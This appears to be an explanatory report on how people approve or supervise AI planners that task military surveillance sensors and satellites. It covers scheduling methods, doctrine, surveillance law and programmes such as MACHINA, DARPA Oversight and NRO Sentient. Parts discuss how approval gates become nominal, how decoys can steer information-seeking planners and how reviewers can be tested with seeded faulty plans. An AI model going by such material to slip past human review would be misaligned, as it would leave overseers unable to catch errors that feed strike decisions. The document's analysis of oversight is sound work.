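# Human approval of AI-planned surveillance and sensor tasking in defense

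## How sensors are tasked and where approval fits

Sensor tasking means deciding which sensor observes which target, when and for how long. Armed forces task drones, patrol aircraft, ship radars and imaging satellites as part of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection of information about adversaries and the places where they operate. They also task telescopes and radars for space domain awareness (SDA), the detection, tracking and characterisation of objects in orbit and the assessment of what they may do.

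Staff officers have long drawn up these schedules themselves, but AI planners increasingly do it. An AI planner is software that turns goals and constraints into a proposed schedule of observations. Some planners use mathematical optimisation, some use a policy learned in simulation, and some use agents built from language models. Certain designs add an approval gate, which prevents a plan from running until a person accepts it. The results of a sensor schedule shape what commanders believe about an adversary and sometimes supply the coordinates for a strike, even though the schedule itself fires no weapon. It therefore matters whether the person at the gate can recognise a bad plan and stop it in the time available, including when the network grows to hundreds of sensors and thousands of targets.

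### Too few sensors

In July 2023, trackers were following about 8,400 working payloads and 44,900 other objects in orbit, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication 3-100, Space Domain Awareness* (2023). A telescope can observe very few of them at once. *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability*, by Harris, Cabello and colleagues, estimates that a typical space domain awareness sensor covers about one square degree. The sky above any one site spans about 20,600 square degrees.

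Observing time is just as limited. Ground-based telescopes generally work at night, and they cannot look close to the sun or moon or see through clouds. They can usually see an object in low orbit only briefly, near sunrise and sunset, when the object is still in sunlight. Radars avoid most of these limits but have others. A dish radar often follows one object at a time. A large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, can follow tens or hundreds, but it is the most expensive kind of radar to build and run.

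Scheduled observations also fail. The Space Force doctrine lists the usual causes: a more important task took the slot, the weather or equipment was bad, the object had manoeuvred, the sensor had wrong or outdated orbital data, or the pass was always going to be poor because it was low on the horizon. If a suspicious object fails to appear, the doctrine calls for operators to immediately task the next several sensors in view by voice, so one miss can take sensor time from several other targets.

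Sensor time is no less scarce closer to the ground. A drone that can spend 12 hours on station has to fly two missions to cover one day, and every schedule leaves some requests unmet.

### One request, from question to answer

Collection management is the staff process that turns a commander's questions, such as whether a particular warship has left port, into prioritised tasks for sensors. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) sets out the steps.

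The request goes first to the staff who manage collection requirements. They check that it comes from someone entitled to ask, and that no earlier or planned observation already answers it. They send it back if it is vague or unrealistic, since a requirement must have clear limits in time, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. Then they rank it against the commander's priorities and translate it into one or more collection requirements, such as a satellite image of the berth and a watch for the ship's radar emissions.

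Next, the staff match requirements to sensors in order of priority until they have nothing left to allocate. They may still be able to fill a few of the remaining requests, for instance by having an aircraft photograph a minor site on its way to an important one. They can pass others to a higher headquarters or carry them into the next planning cycle. The requests they can fill go on a collection task list. In a large operation, a working group settles conflicts and drafts the list, and a joint collection management board endorses it. The staff who control the aircraft or satellites then choose tactics and issue orders. After the sensor collects the data, specialists process and interpret it and send the commander an answer, which will probably lead to further questions.

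People approved sensor plans at several points along this chain long before AI planners arrived, and the chain was designed to give them time to do so. Newman and DeSena (2013), in *Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management*, described American collection management as running on a 24-hour cycle, with improvised procedures for anything that came up in between. They also observed that plans quickly become outdated once targets start to move. British doctrine has a faster process for such cases, called dynamic tasking, which redirects a sensor already in use. Someone submits an eight-line request, usually over secure chat, and one authorized manager weighs it against the current plan. Standing procedures must define the limits of that manager's authority and when to refer a decision upward.

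When the best sensor belongs to another organisation, getting a new request through its approval process can take so long that the target has probably gone, according to *Rethinking Collection Management to Better Track Mobile Targets* (Flanagan, Lungulescu and Richey, 2024), a paper from the research organisation MITRE. The paper gives the example of a ship, which needs an occasional look in port and a few more on a straight course in open ocean. When the ship manoeuvres through crowded water, it may need frequent looks from several kinds of sensor, so there are more decisions to make and less time for each.

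### MACHINA, step by step

The U.S. Space Force's MACHINA system automates most of this chain for a worldwide network of telescopes. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) described the system while it was in beta development.

An operator starts with an objective, a mission-level goal such as maintaining the catalogue of known objects or keeping custody of one satellite. Custody means knowing where a target is accurately enough to find it again when needed. The objective has a start time, an end time and a priority. MACHINA breaks it into intents, which name a target and the constraints on observing it. Intents generate collection requests, each pairing one target with one sensor. A scheduler then fits the requests into a timetable for the whole network, searching for the arrangement that scores highest on a configurable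 reward function without breaking the constraints.

After the telescopes take their images, software finds the stars and any target in each one, measures the target's position, matches it to a catalogued object and updates the estimate of its orbit, as Harris and colleagues describe. The new estimate feeds the next round of tasking. Because MACHINA re-plans as the sky and the operators' aims change, the telescopes may by midnight be following a different timetable from the one someone approved at dusk. The objectives or intents that start the process can also come from another machine instead of a person.

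### What the scheduler maximises

A reward function puts a number on how useful an observation would be. A simple version for one time slot looks like this:

V = Σ xᵢⱼ (wᵢ · gᵢ · pᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)

The term xᵢⱼ equals 1 if sensor j observes target i and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the target's priority, gᵢ is the information a successful look would yield, pᵢⱼ is the chance the look succeeds, and cᵢⱼ is the penalty for making it, such as time lost turning the telescope. The scheduler picks the x values that make V largest. Each sensor can observe at most one target, the target has to be visible to it, and a second look at the same target in the same slot adds no benefit.

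Take two telescopes, A and B, and three targets, with costs set to zero. The numbers are invented.

| Target | Priority | Information gain | Chance of success, A | Chance of success, B | Value, A | Value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite under close watch | 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Satellite that has just manoeuvred | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 (below horizon) | 7.2 | 0 |
| Debris, unseen for days | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

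A planner that picks the most valuable observation first assigns telescope A to the satellite under close watch, for a value of 9.0. That leaves telescope B with the debris, for a total of 11.0. The better plan assigns A to the manoeuvring satellite and B to the one under close watch, for a total of 15.2. If only the priority weights change, and all three are set to 1 so that only information counts, the best plan still assigns A to the manoeuvring satellite but moves B to the debris, leaving the satellite under close watch unobserved.

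If two telescopes can each observe one of three targets or stay idle, there are 4 × 4 = 16 joint choices, and a person could check them all. In general, N targets and M sensors give up to (N + 1)^M joint choices. Twenty telescopes and a thousand objects give about 10^60 for a single time slot.

When the values simply add up, as in the table, standard algorithms find the best matching quickly, even for large problems. Scheduling becomes much harder when choices affect one another over time. The time a telescope takes to reach its next target depends on where it was pointing before, and minimising that turning time is already a form of the travelling salesman problem, as *Scheduling Discovery in the 2020s* (2019) points out. Each observation also changes the value of the next one, and its result is uncertain until it arrives. Computer scientists class telescope scheduling as NP-hard, which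 means that no known method guarantees the best answer without, in the worst case, a solving time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Genetic Algorithms for Starshade Retargeting in Space-Based Telescopes* (2019) also describes this difficulty.

So engineers take shortcuts. In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), satellites choose from a fixed menu of pointing directions at fixed times, which keeps the problem small enough for an integer program, a standard optimisation method. Newman and DeSena list other shortcuts, including planning only a short way ahead, stopping a search once its answer is good enough, and allowing only small changes to a plan that decision-makers have already approved. These shortcuts can work at scale, and at least one classical scheduler has handled about 20,000 objects with 24 sensors.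 But the timetable that reaches an approver is usually a good one that the software found in the time it had. No one reviewing it can confirm that it is the best, so they can judge only whether it serves the purpose.

Learned planners change what a person reviews. *VISTA* (Leiva-Vélez, Claudio Quiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested in simulation, that does its heavy computing in advance. A neural network learns through trial and error, over many simulated runs, which choices keep uncertainty low across the catalogue. In use, each sensor runs its own copy of the network, considers a short list of candidate objects and picks the next one to observe. In a large scenario, this left 97.5% less uncertainty after five hours than the strongest classical method in the comparison, although the simulated objects never manoeuvred. Such a planner need not produce a timetable, so a person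 could instead approve the trained policy before it goes into service, or each choice as it comes.

### Where a person can step in

Approval fits naturally at four points in a system like MACHINA. A person can set or confirm the priorities, which are the weights in the formula. They can approve an objective, such as keeping custody of one satellite until Friday. They can review the whole schedule before it runs. Or they can approve each allocation of a telescope to a target.

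Approving priorities takes far less work than approving allocations. In the toy case, there are three priority numbers to approve, compared with 120 allocations an hour for two telescopes with one-minute slots. But a person who approves only the priorities does not see where the telescopes will point, and the table shows that changing the weights can unintentionally drop a target. One operator told Fitzgerald and colleagues that a human should keep final approval of the schedule, but the workflow they describe does not include that step.

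Each kind of approval can also work in two ways. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects. If the reviewer is busy or has stepped away, an observation that needs consent waits, and the target may pass out of view. Under management by exception, the observation goes ahead without anyone having looked at the plan.

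Many writers call consent "human in the loop" and exception "human on the loop", but usage varies. Flanagan and colleagues use "human in the loop" to mean that people do the scheduling themselves, and "human on the loop" to mean any mixture of people and automation. A programme can use either label accurately without specifying what happens when nobody answers.

### How a sensor plan goes wrong

The simplest failure is looking in the wrong place. A telescope points at the object's predicted position, which comes from an orbit estimate that may be old or poor. A first estimate made from one site can be good enough for that site to find the object again but too poor for a telescope on another continent, which would have pointed at empty sky in nine of ten simulated launches that Harris and colleagues ran. On an approval screen, such an allocation looks sensible because it has an important target,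 an available sensor and a valid time. The reviewer has no reason to object unless the screen also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Neglect is harder to see. The debris in the table gets no observation, and if nothing else changed, its information gain would have to rise from 4 to more than 12.4 before the planner assigned either telescope to it. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues warn that planners designed to maximise immediate value favour attractive targets and poorly track objects that are hard to see or whose positions are quickly becoming uncertain. Someone who approves allocations one by one will never catch this, because an observation that the planner leaves out produces no request to approve. They would need to see the whole schedule or the targets missing from it.

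The UK Ministry of Defence counts camouflage, concealment and deception of sensors among the basic limits on ISR. Planners that reward information gain may be especially vulnerable to deception because they direct sensors towards whatever looks uncertain, so an adversary who can create uncertainty with a decoy can steer the sensors. A human reviewer may help if they know from another source that the object is a decoy.

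Surveillance can also reveal the observer's interest. A telescope is passive, so a satellite cannot detect it, but a target can detect radar transmissions, and a patrol aircraft that appears twice in a day signals interest. Armed forces deliberately use surveillance platforms for presence and signalling. The formula above has no term for revealing interest, so a planner will not account for it unless someone adds one.

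The most serious failure occurs after the observation, when software attaches a new sighting to the wrong object. An operator told Fitzgerald and colleagues that the current system would confuse two objects if they swapped places during a gap in coverage. After such an error, the planner schedules follow-up observations along a false track, and these can seem to confirm it. Under British doctrine, ISR supplies targeting staff with target acquisition and near-real-time coordinates, so an error in the catalogue can affect a strike decision. Approving the observation beforehand cannot catch this error, so someone has to check the track again before anyone acts on it.

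### Tests for real oversight

Oversight is real when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to stop or change a bad plan, and does so often enough to affect outcomes. An outsider can check each of these conditions.

The time available for approval runs from when a plan appears until the last moment the sensor can still do something else. It has to be longer than a competent person needs to find a fault in the plan while other plans wait in the queue.

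The reviewer needs to see the plan, how old the estimates behind it are, which targets it leaves out and the next-best plan. They also need some knowledge that did not come from the planner, because otherwise they can only check whether its conclusions follow from its own premises.

A reviewer has authority if they can reject a plan without asking anyone and have a fallback plan to use instead. The fallback matters because few people will reject a plan if doing so leaves the telescopes idle for the night.

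Measurable effect is the most awkward of the four to assess. A near-zero override rate (the share of machine proposals that people reject or change) could mean that the planner is excellent or that tired reviewers are clicking "accept", and the approval log looks the same either way. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to add plans with known faults to the queue, then count how many the reviewers catch and how many sound plans they reject or make worse.

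## What doctrine and law require of human judgment

None of the main public rules in the United States, Britain or NATO requires a person to approve each pairing of a sensor with a target. The best-known American rule on human judgment governs weapons. Military doctrine puts people in charge of priorities and collection plans, but leaves open how closely they must examine what a planner proposes. Intelligence law limits whom the armed forces may watch and by what means, regardless of how good the schedule is. Classified rules may be stricter.

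### The weapons directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires that anyone who commands or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. That phrase is central to this debate. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

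Ordinary sensor tasking falls outside the directive for two reasons. First, the directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as imaging satellites, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, such as MACHINA, the Space Force's telescope scheduler. Second, its standard for human judgment applies to the use of force. The exclusions do not cover an armed drone, which is a weapon system even when it only films, but choosing which road it films is not a use of force.

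The omission looks deliberate. The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already excluded unarmed, unmanned platforms. In 2023 the department extended that exclusion to unarmed platforms with people on board and added another for systems that are not weapons.

The directive covers some sensors because they are part of a weapon, such as the radar that a warship's air-defence system may use to find, track and rank incoming missiles. The directive's glossary lists acquiring, tracking and prioritising potential targets among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, as long as an operator still decides which targets to engage. Software may therefore point the sensor even where the directive applies.

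The directive also does not require a human decision for every shot. A US government white paper of August 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no single level of judgment suits every case. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats at the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate in 2016. Under management by exception, a ship's crew may supervise a defensive system while it selects and fires at incoming missiles. Such systems are exempt from the senior review that the directive requires for most other autonomous weapons.

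Most of the directive's requirements apply before anyone uses the weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Developers must test it against adversaries who adapt. The operator's screen must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's, and operators must have a clear procedure for switching functions off. The requirement closest to an approval gate applies during an engagement, when a weapon that cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get more input from an operator.

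### A rewrite with a September deadline

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the pace and, in a letter that month, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations (Gallego, 2026). Targeting recommendations, which sensor plans help to produce, are outside the directive's current scope because they are not weapons. Senator Mark Kelly took a narrower approach. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that he added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in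 authority over lethal force. A rule of that kind would not change how sensors are allocated.

Outsiders have little information for judging how the Pentagon applies the existing rule. The department had revealed little about which weapons had gone through the directive's reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when the Just Security article appeared. *Decisions without deciders*, an essay The Space Review published after 2 August, still treated the January 2023 text as the rule in force. The exclusions for unarmed platforms and non-weapons come from that text, so they need checking against any later version.

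### Who approves collection

US joint intelligence doctrine divides collection management into collection requirements management, which determines what to collect, and collection operations management, which schedules and controls the sensors. The commander approves the priority intelligence requirements, a short list of questions that the intelligence effort is meant to answer. Joint doctrine also defines a "collection management authority", the power to establish, prioritise and validate a theatre's collection requirements and to set guidance for sensor tasking. An officer could exercise that power by setting the rules a scheduler follows, without seeing the resulting schedule.

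Commanders are supposed to follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The U.S. Space Force doctrine on space domain awareness is less binding. Its foreword describes it as official advice and "not directive", and the public copy is still marked as a draft. Operators would not be obliged to approve every observation even if the doctrine said they should. It also advises re-tasking sensors by voice as soon as a satellite fails to appear, which leaves little time for a second person to approve anything.

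British doctrine comes closer to human approval of the plan itself. In a large operation, a board endorses the collection task list, but it does not see the detailed schedule that follows from it. The manager who handles dynamic tasking rules on individual changes. Standing procedures set the limits of that role, so a command could presumably write procedures that let software make routine changes and refer the rest to a person.

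In both countries, doctrine makes clear who is responsible for a sensor plan. It gives much less guidance on how long that person should spend on the plan or what they need to see, and an officer can be fully accountable for a plan they have never read.

### Permission to look

A separate approval covers whether the armed forces may watch someone at all. A schedule's legality doesn't depend on how useful or efficient it is, and the people who judge legality are often lawyers with no view on where a telescope should point.

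Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, allows US intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States. When agencies collect inside the country, or against US persons abroad, they must use the least intrusive technique feasible. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 also requires a court order for most electronic surveillance conducted inside the country for foreign intelligence.

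Under the Defense Department's 2016 Manual 5240.01, intelligence staff may intentionally collect information about a US person only if they reasonably believe it is needed for an authorised mission and it fits one of several listed categories, such as counterintelligence. If the collection is likely to bring in a large amount of such information, or especially sensitive information, the head of the intelligence component or a delegate must decide whether to proceed.

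These permissions apply to a mission, a method or a target, not to each movement of a camera, and many last for months. A planner can treat them as constraints, such as a boundary that no drone may film across. If the boundary is in the wrong place, every schedule that complies with it may still be unlawful, and a reviewer who checks only whether the drones are well used will not notice.

Overhead imagery is harder to assess in advance. Under the manual, an overhead image does not count as information about a US person until something links it to a specific US person. Software can make that link days after the aircraft has landed by combining the image with other records. Approving the flight cannot settle whether the later use is lawful, so someone has to check again when analysts combine the data. An aircraft filming a border town raises many of these questions, while space domain awareness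 raises few because its targets are objects in orbit.

NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. The ban covers only what other law already prohibits. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, criticized the memorandum for paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

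The limits of the law matter more now that the Pentagon is removing limits set by its suppliers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures against it. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. There are reasons not to let a supplier veto a military operation, but without such vetoes, the main checks on what the software may be used to watch are the law and the officials who apply it.

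### Rules for military AI in general

The department's broader AI principles, adopted in February 2020 and reproduced in Directive 3000.09, do apply to sensor planners. Staff must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. They must understand it well enough for their role and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A Space Force team could meet all these requirements with a trained operator who watches the telescopes and can halt them, without anyone approving the schedule first.

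Department-wide policy has since put more weight on speed. The Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and broad orders to open up data.

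NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Management by exception would meet this requirement, and a good procedure for correcting mistakes afterward might too. The memorandum also gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems generally. A rule on sensor planners would fit better in that policy than in a directive about weapons.

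Written principles are also weak evidence of practice. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. Officials had acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects surveyed included work on seeing through camouflage and recognising targets, which both involve sensing more than firing.

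British and NATO policies use similar language, as a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, shows. Britain's policy on AI in defence, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the framework around it calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. The British policy covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to a sensor planner in a way that the American weapons directive does not. All these texts use the word "appropriate" instead of specifying a time limit or a procedure, and leave each programme to decide what it means.

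### Should rules on force reach the sensors?

By the time an officer decides whether to strike, earlier decisions about sensors have largely determined what that officer knows. Suppose there is an even chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher. A sensor recognises launchers correctly nine times in ten, and mistakes other vehicles for launchers one time in ten. (These numbers are invented.) After one positive report, the chance that the vehicle is a launcher is 90%. After a second, independent positive report it is

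(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 98.8%

If the planner sends the second sensor elsewhere, an officer who strikes on the first report will be wrong one time in ten. Striking only after two positive reports would cut the error rate to about one in eighty. Even if the officer judges the available evidence well and complies with Directive 3000.09, the planner's choice will have made the strike riskier.

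The evidence for a strike can become outdated before the weapons arrive. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones reach them. It is unclear whether the original human choice of target still covers tanks that have left the formation. Whether anyone kept a sensor on the tanks for those 20 minutes is a matter of collection management, which the weapons directive does not govern.

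An essay in The Space Review makes the most direct complaint that the directive "does not reach the allocation layer". In a crisis, many consequential choices, such as whose data traffic slows first or when a company may release an image, look like engineering settings. Computer logs show what the software did but rarely which alternatives it scored and rejected. The essay proposes that the software record its observations and confidence levels, the options and their scores, and the model version. It also calls for a named authority who can override an allocation in an emergency and answer for it. It does not call for an approval gate, because no process with a human in the loop could keep up with the volume. The essay argues more convincingly that the rules have a gap than that the gap is dangerous, since it cites no case in which an unexamined sensor allocation led to harm.

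Others would change the definition of a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and directs a strike is an autonomous weapon system. Their formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would still exclude a telescope scheduler. But they also write that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include almost any sensor planner and perhaps weather forecasting software.

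Under the directive's procedures, such a broad rule would require two rounds of senior approval for a sensor planner. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets also requires a new review, so retraining a learned scheduler could send it back to two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That is a lot of scrutiny for software that typically errs by spending a minute on empty sky, a mistake the next pass can often correct. The rule would also be unlikely to make a person approve every observation, since the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

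The law of war already places some requirements on how commanders use sensors. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Britain is a party to the protocol, and the United States, which is not, accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international war crimes tribunal said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and use the technical means they have to identify targets. On that view, a commander who strikes after one look when an idle drone could have provided a second may have broken the law, even if software was responsible for scheduling the drone.

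This duty does not apply to routine surveillance, which addresses much of the concern about burdening low-risk decisions. But whether a second look was feasible depends on what else the drone could have been doing, which investigators can establish only if someone kept a record of the alternatives. The Space Review's proposed records would therefore be most useful for schedules that feed target coordinates to a strike. Those schedules are difficult to identify in advance, because an observation made on Monday to maintain a catalogue may supply target coordinates on Friday. Any stricter check has to apply both when the sensor collects the observation and when someone reuses it for targeting.

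## What space and ISR programmes have done with the approval step

The rules leave each programme to decide how closely people examine a sensor plan. The public records of two large American efforts to automate satellite tasking show how they approached that choice, and neither describes a person approving each observation. A person picks the targets or asks a question, software works out which satellite should observe and when, and a person watches the results. Officials usually justify this by saying people cannot keep up with the work. A proposed system for planning air operations would keep more human review, but nobody has built it.

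### Custody of a thousand targets

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme called Oversight, which is about watching targets from orbit, not supervising software. DARPA wants satellites to keep custody of up to 1,000 targets at once, in peace and in war, while both the targets and the available satellites keep changing.

DARPA's official programme summary, *Oversight*, gives two reasons for taking operators out of routine work. Today's most sophisticated satellites need human operators, which "does not scale well" to many targets. Relying on individual ground-station operators also adds delay, which makes the data less useful to forces in the field. Hiring more people might ease the workload, but each request would still have to wait for an operator.

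Delay matters because a satellite in low orbit can see any one place for only minutes at a time. The trade site SatNews describes a design by the defence company BAE Systems in which, to keep custody of a target, a satellite that is about to lose it automatically hands it to a neighbour. If an operator had to approve each handover, being busy for five minutes could mean losing a target. An operator who supervised hundreds of targets by exception could examine few of the handovers.

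DARPA's solution is an operator "overseeing at an aggregate level", a phrase the summary does not define. The operator might approve the list of targets, rank them, or only watch a display of how many the system is following. A display showing 970 out of 1,000 would reveal that 30 targets were lost, but not that one of the 970 tracks had switched to the wrong truck.

SatNews reports that BAE's current work should ensure the software can allocate and task sensors, in the site's words, "without human intervention", but DARPA's summary includes an operator. Both descriptions fit a system in which someone supervises the overall operation but nobody approves individual tasks.

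In March 2023, DARPA named Apogee Research, BAE Systems, and Systems & Technology Research as contractors for its Oversight programme. DARPA's *Oversight Program Aims to Make Space Domain More Tactically Relevant* (2023) set out the schedule. Phase 1 would last 15 months, with an optional three more, and define what the software had to track and how its parts would connect. Phase 2 would take a year and run the software on real hardware. DARPA then aimed to move it to spacecraft in orbit by fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. The programme manager, Lael Rudd, said that success would let the military track targets on a large scale "with fewer operators than is possible today".

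The programme has fallen behind that schedule. BAE won a $7 million Phase 1 contract in May 2023, SatNews reported. The company then demonstrated a custody mission on simulated satellites and sensors, according to Intelligence Community News' *BAE Systems secures contract for DARPA's Oversight program*. It did not announce its $16 million Phase 2 award until 10 December 2025, more than two months into fiscal 2026. BAE now has to move its algorithms onto satellites and ground stations and run tougher simulations before any trial in orbit. Neither DARPA nor BAE appears to have announced such a trial since, so Oversight is best treated as a prototype.

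### Sentient and the analyst's role

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, made a similar argument a decade ago for a research programme called Sentient. NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), a formerly secret summary released with redactions, said that automated tasking was "more critical than ever" because intelligence requirements were growing while manpower shrank.

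Sentient was meant to replace the step-by-step collection process with a continuous loop. Analysts would first break an intelligence problem into "mission threads", which set out the signs to look for, the sensors that might detect them and possible ways to target them. Software would then combine data from different kinds of sensors, learn normal patterns of activity and flag anything unusual. It would also identify missing information and task satellites to collect it where feasible. Intelligence agencies call this tipping and cueing, because a detection by one sensor triggers collection by another. Analysts would receive alerts, images and a display to help them "understand the automated decisions".

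NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) describes the goal as "analyst-driven machine automation to enable autonomous tasking". The mission threads largely explain how tasking can be both analyst-driven and autonomous. Analysts decide in advance what deserves attention, and the software applies their decision to each new situation. Talking points from September 2016, which the NRO (2019) also released, promised to involve analysts "throughout the cycle" while tasking ran at machine speed. At that speed, people can act only before tasking starts or after it finishes.

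The papers give less detail on whether an analyst could stop a collection. Sentient's training covered how to develop mission threads, monitor alerts and retrieve images. The unredacted text doesn't mention a lesson on rejecting a tasking decision, but the redacted passages might.

Betty Sapp, a former NRO director, claimed that Sentient had produced intelligence that "human-in-the-loop systems would have missed", according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Sentient (intelligence analysis system)*. The claim is plausible, since software can compare far more data than a team of analysts can. But the quotation includes no figures and covers only what people would have missed. To judge whether people should have kept a larger role, an outsider would also need to know what the software missed and how often it tasked a satellite without finding anything.

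Sentient began as a demonstration, but the NRO later ran it on real data. In 2021 it detected an object less than 10 metres long that did not look like a typical aircraft, according to records described by The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government files. The detection doesn't establish whether Sentient's automated tasking, which decides where to point satellites next, was in service, or whether anyone approved that tasking.

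### More satellites than operators can manage

The NRO has since acquired many more satellites to task. In September 2025, then-director Chris Scolese said the agency had launched more than 200 in 24 to 30 months, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites*. Many belong to a "proliferated" constellation, which uses large numbers of smaller, cheaper satellites in low orbit. Jamison (2026) reported in *NRO Sends Third 2026 Architecture Mission Into Orbit With NROL-179 Launch* that the constellation's 14th launch, the third of 2026, took place in June.

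In a May statement on Scolese's plans for AI, the NRO (2026) forecast that such growth "will exceed the capacity of what human operators can effectively manage". The statement does not specify how many satellites one operator can handle or which part of the work would become unmanageable first. Keeping a satellite working, pointing its camera and interpreting its images are different jobs, so a shortage of people for one does not prove that nobody has time to approve another.

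Users still compete for satellites, even though there are more of them. In August, Bill Adkins, the NRO's second-in-command, said, "We have considerable capability, but it's not infinite" (NRO, 2026). He was arguing for systems that can quickly change priorities in a crisis. A crisis is also when a mistaken change could do the most harm and a reviewer would have the least time to catch it.

Scolese's successor, Roger Mason, wants to go further. Before the Senate confirmed him in July (Edwards, 2026, *Roger Mason Confirmed as NRO Director*), he told senators in written answers that "manual steps must be automated" and that collection must happen at machine speed (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2026, *Additional Questions for Dr. Roger Mason*). Asked how to judge future collection, he named the speed, persistence and resilience of the intelligence delivered, but a system could do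 well on the first two while photographing the wrong target.

The same document offers rare evidence of where human judgment has moved. The committee said that tipping and cueing between satellites had grown by "orders of magnitude" in recent years. The NRO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which specialises in imagery and maps, each employ specialists who build the models behind it. The committee described these specialists as "low density, high demand", meaning there are too few of them. If their models determine which detections should trigger which follow-up observations, one modelling decision could affect thousands of taskings. Reviewing the model carefully could therefore achieve more than thousands of hurried approvals, but a mistake the review missed would recur until someone noticed the pattern.

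### Asking for intelligence in plain English

Operators used to control each satellite individually, with instructions that Scolese summarised as "satellite X, do this". He wants users to ask the whole constellation a question instead. In his example, a user would ask how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait and "the system could go off and do it". AI would choose the sensors, angles and times, then combine the results into one report. In its May statement, the NRO described this as making tasking "conversational rather than complex".

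A question about how many ships are in a strait leaves a lot for the software to decide. Fishing boats may or may not count as ships. The user may want a single snapshot or a count over several hours, and may not care exactly where the strait ends. Answering the question will probably also take another target's place in the schedule. British collection staff are supposed to return a request that is too vague, but software designed to be helpful may fill the gaps by itself. If it ignores vessels shorter than 50 metres, a user who receives only the final count has no way to know.

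One remedy would be for the software to show its interpretation of the question before it tasks a satellite: the area, the time window, the smallest vessel it will count and the observations it will displace. A busy user could check these details faster than a full schedule. This would not reveal every bad choice of sensor, but users would be approving the part they can judge better than the software, because only they know what they meant by the question.

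Scolese spoke of what the system "could" do, so the plain-English interface was still a plan in September 2025. AI-assisted tasking is further along. By May 2026 the NRO was increasingly using AI models, including for satellite tasking, and had built a computing environment to test them, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. Two small research satellites called Big Impact have also tested autonomous operations. None of these accounts specifies which tasking decisions the models make alone.

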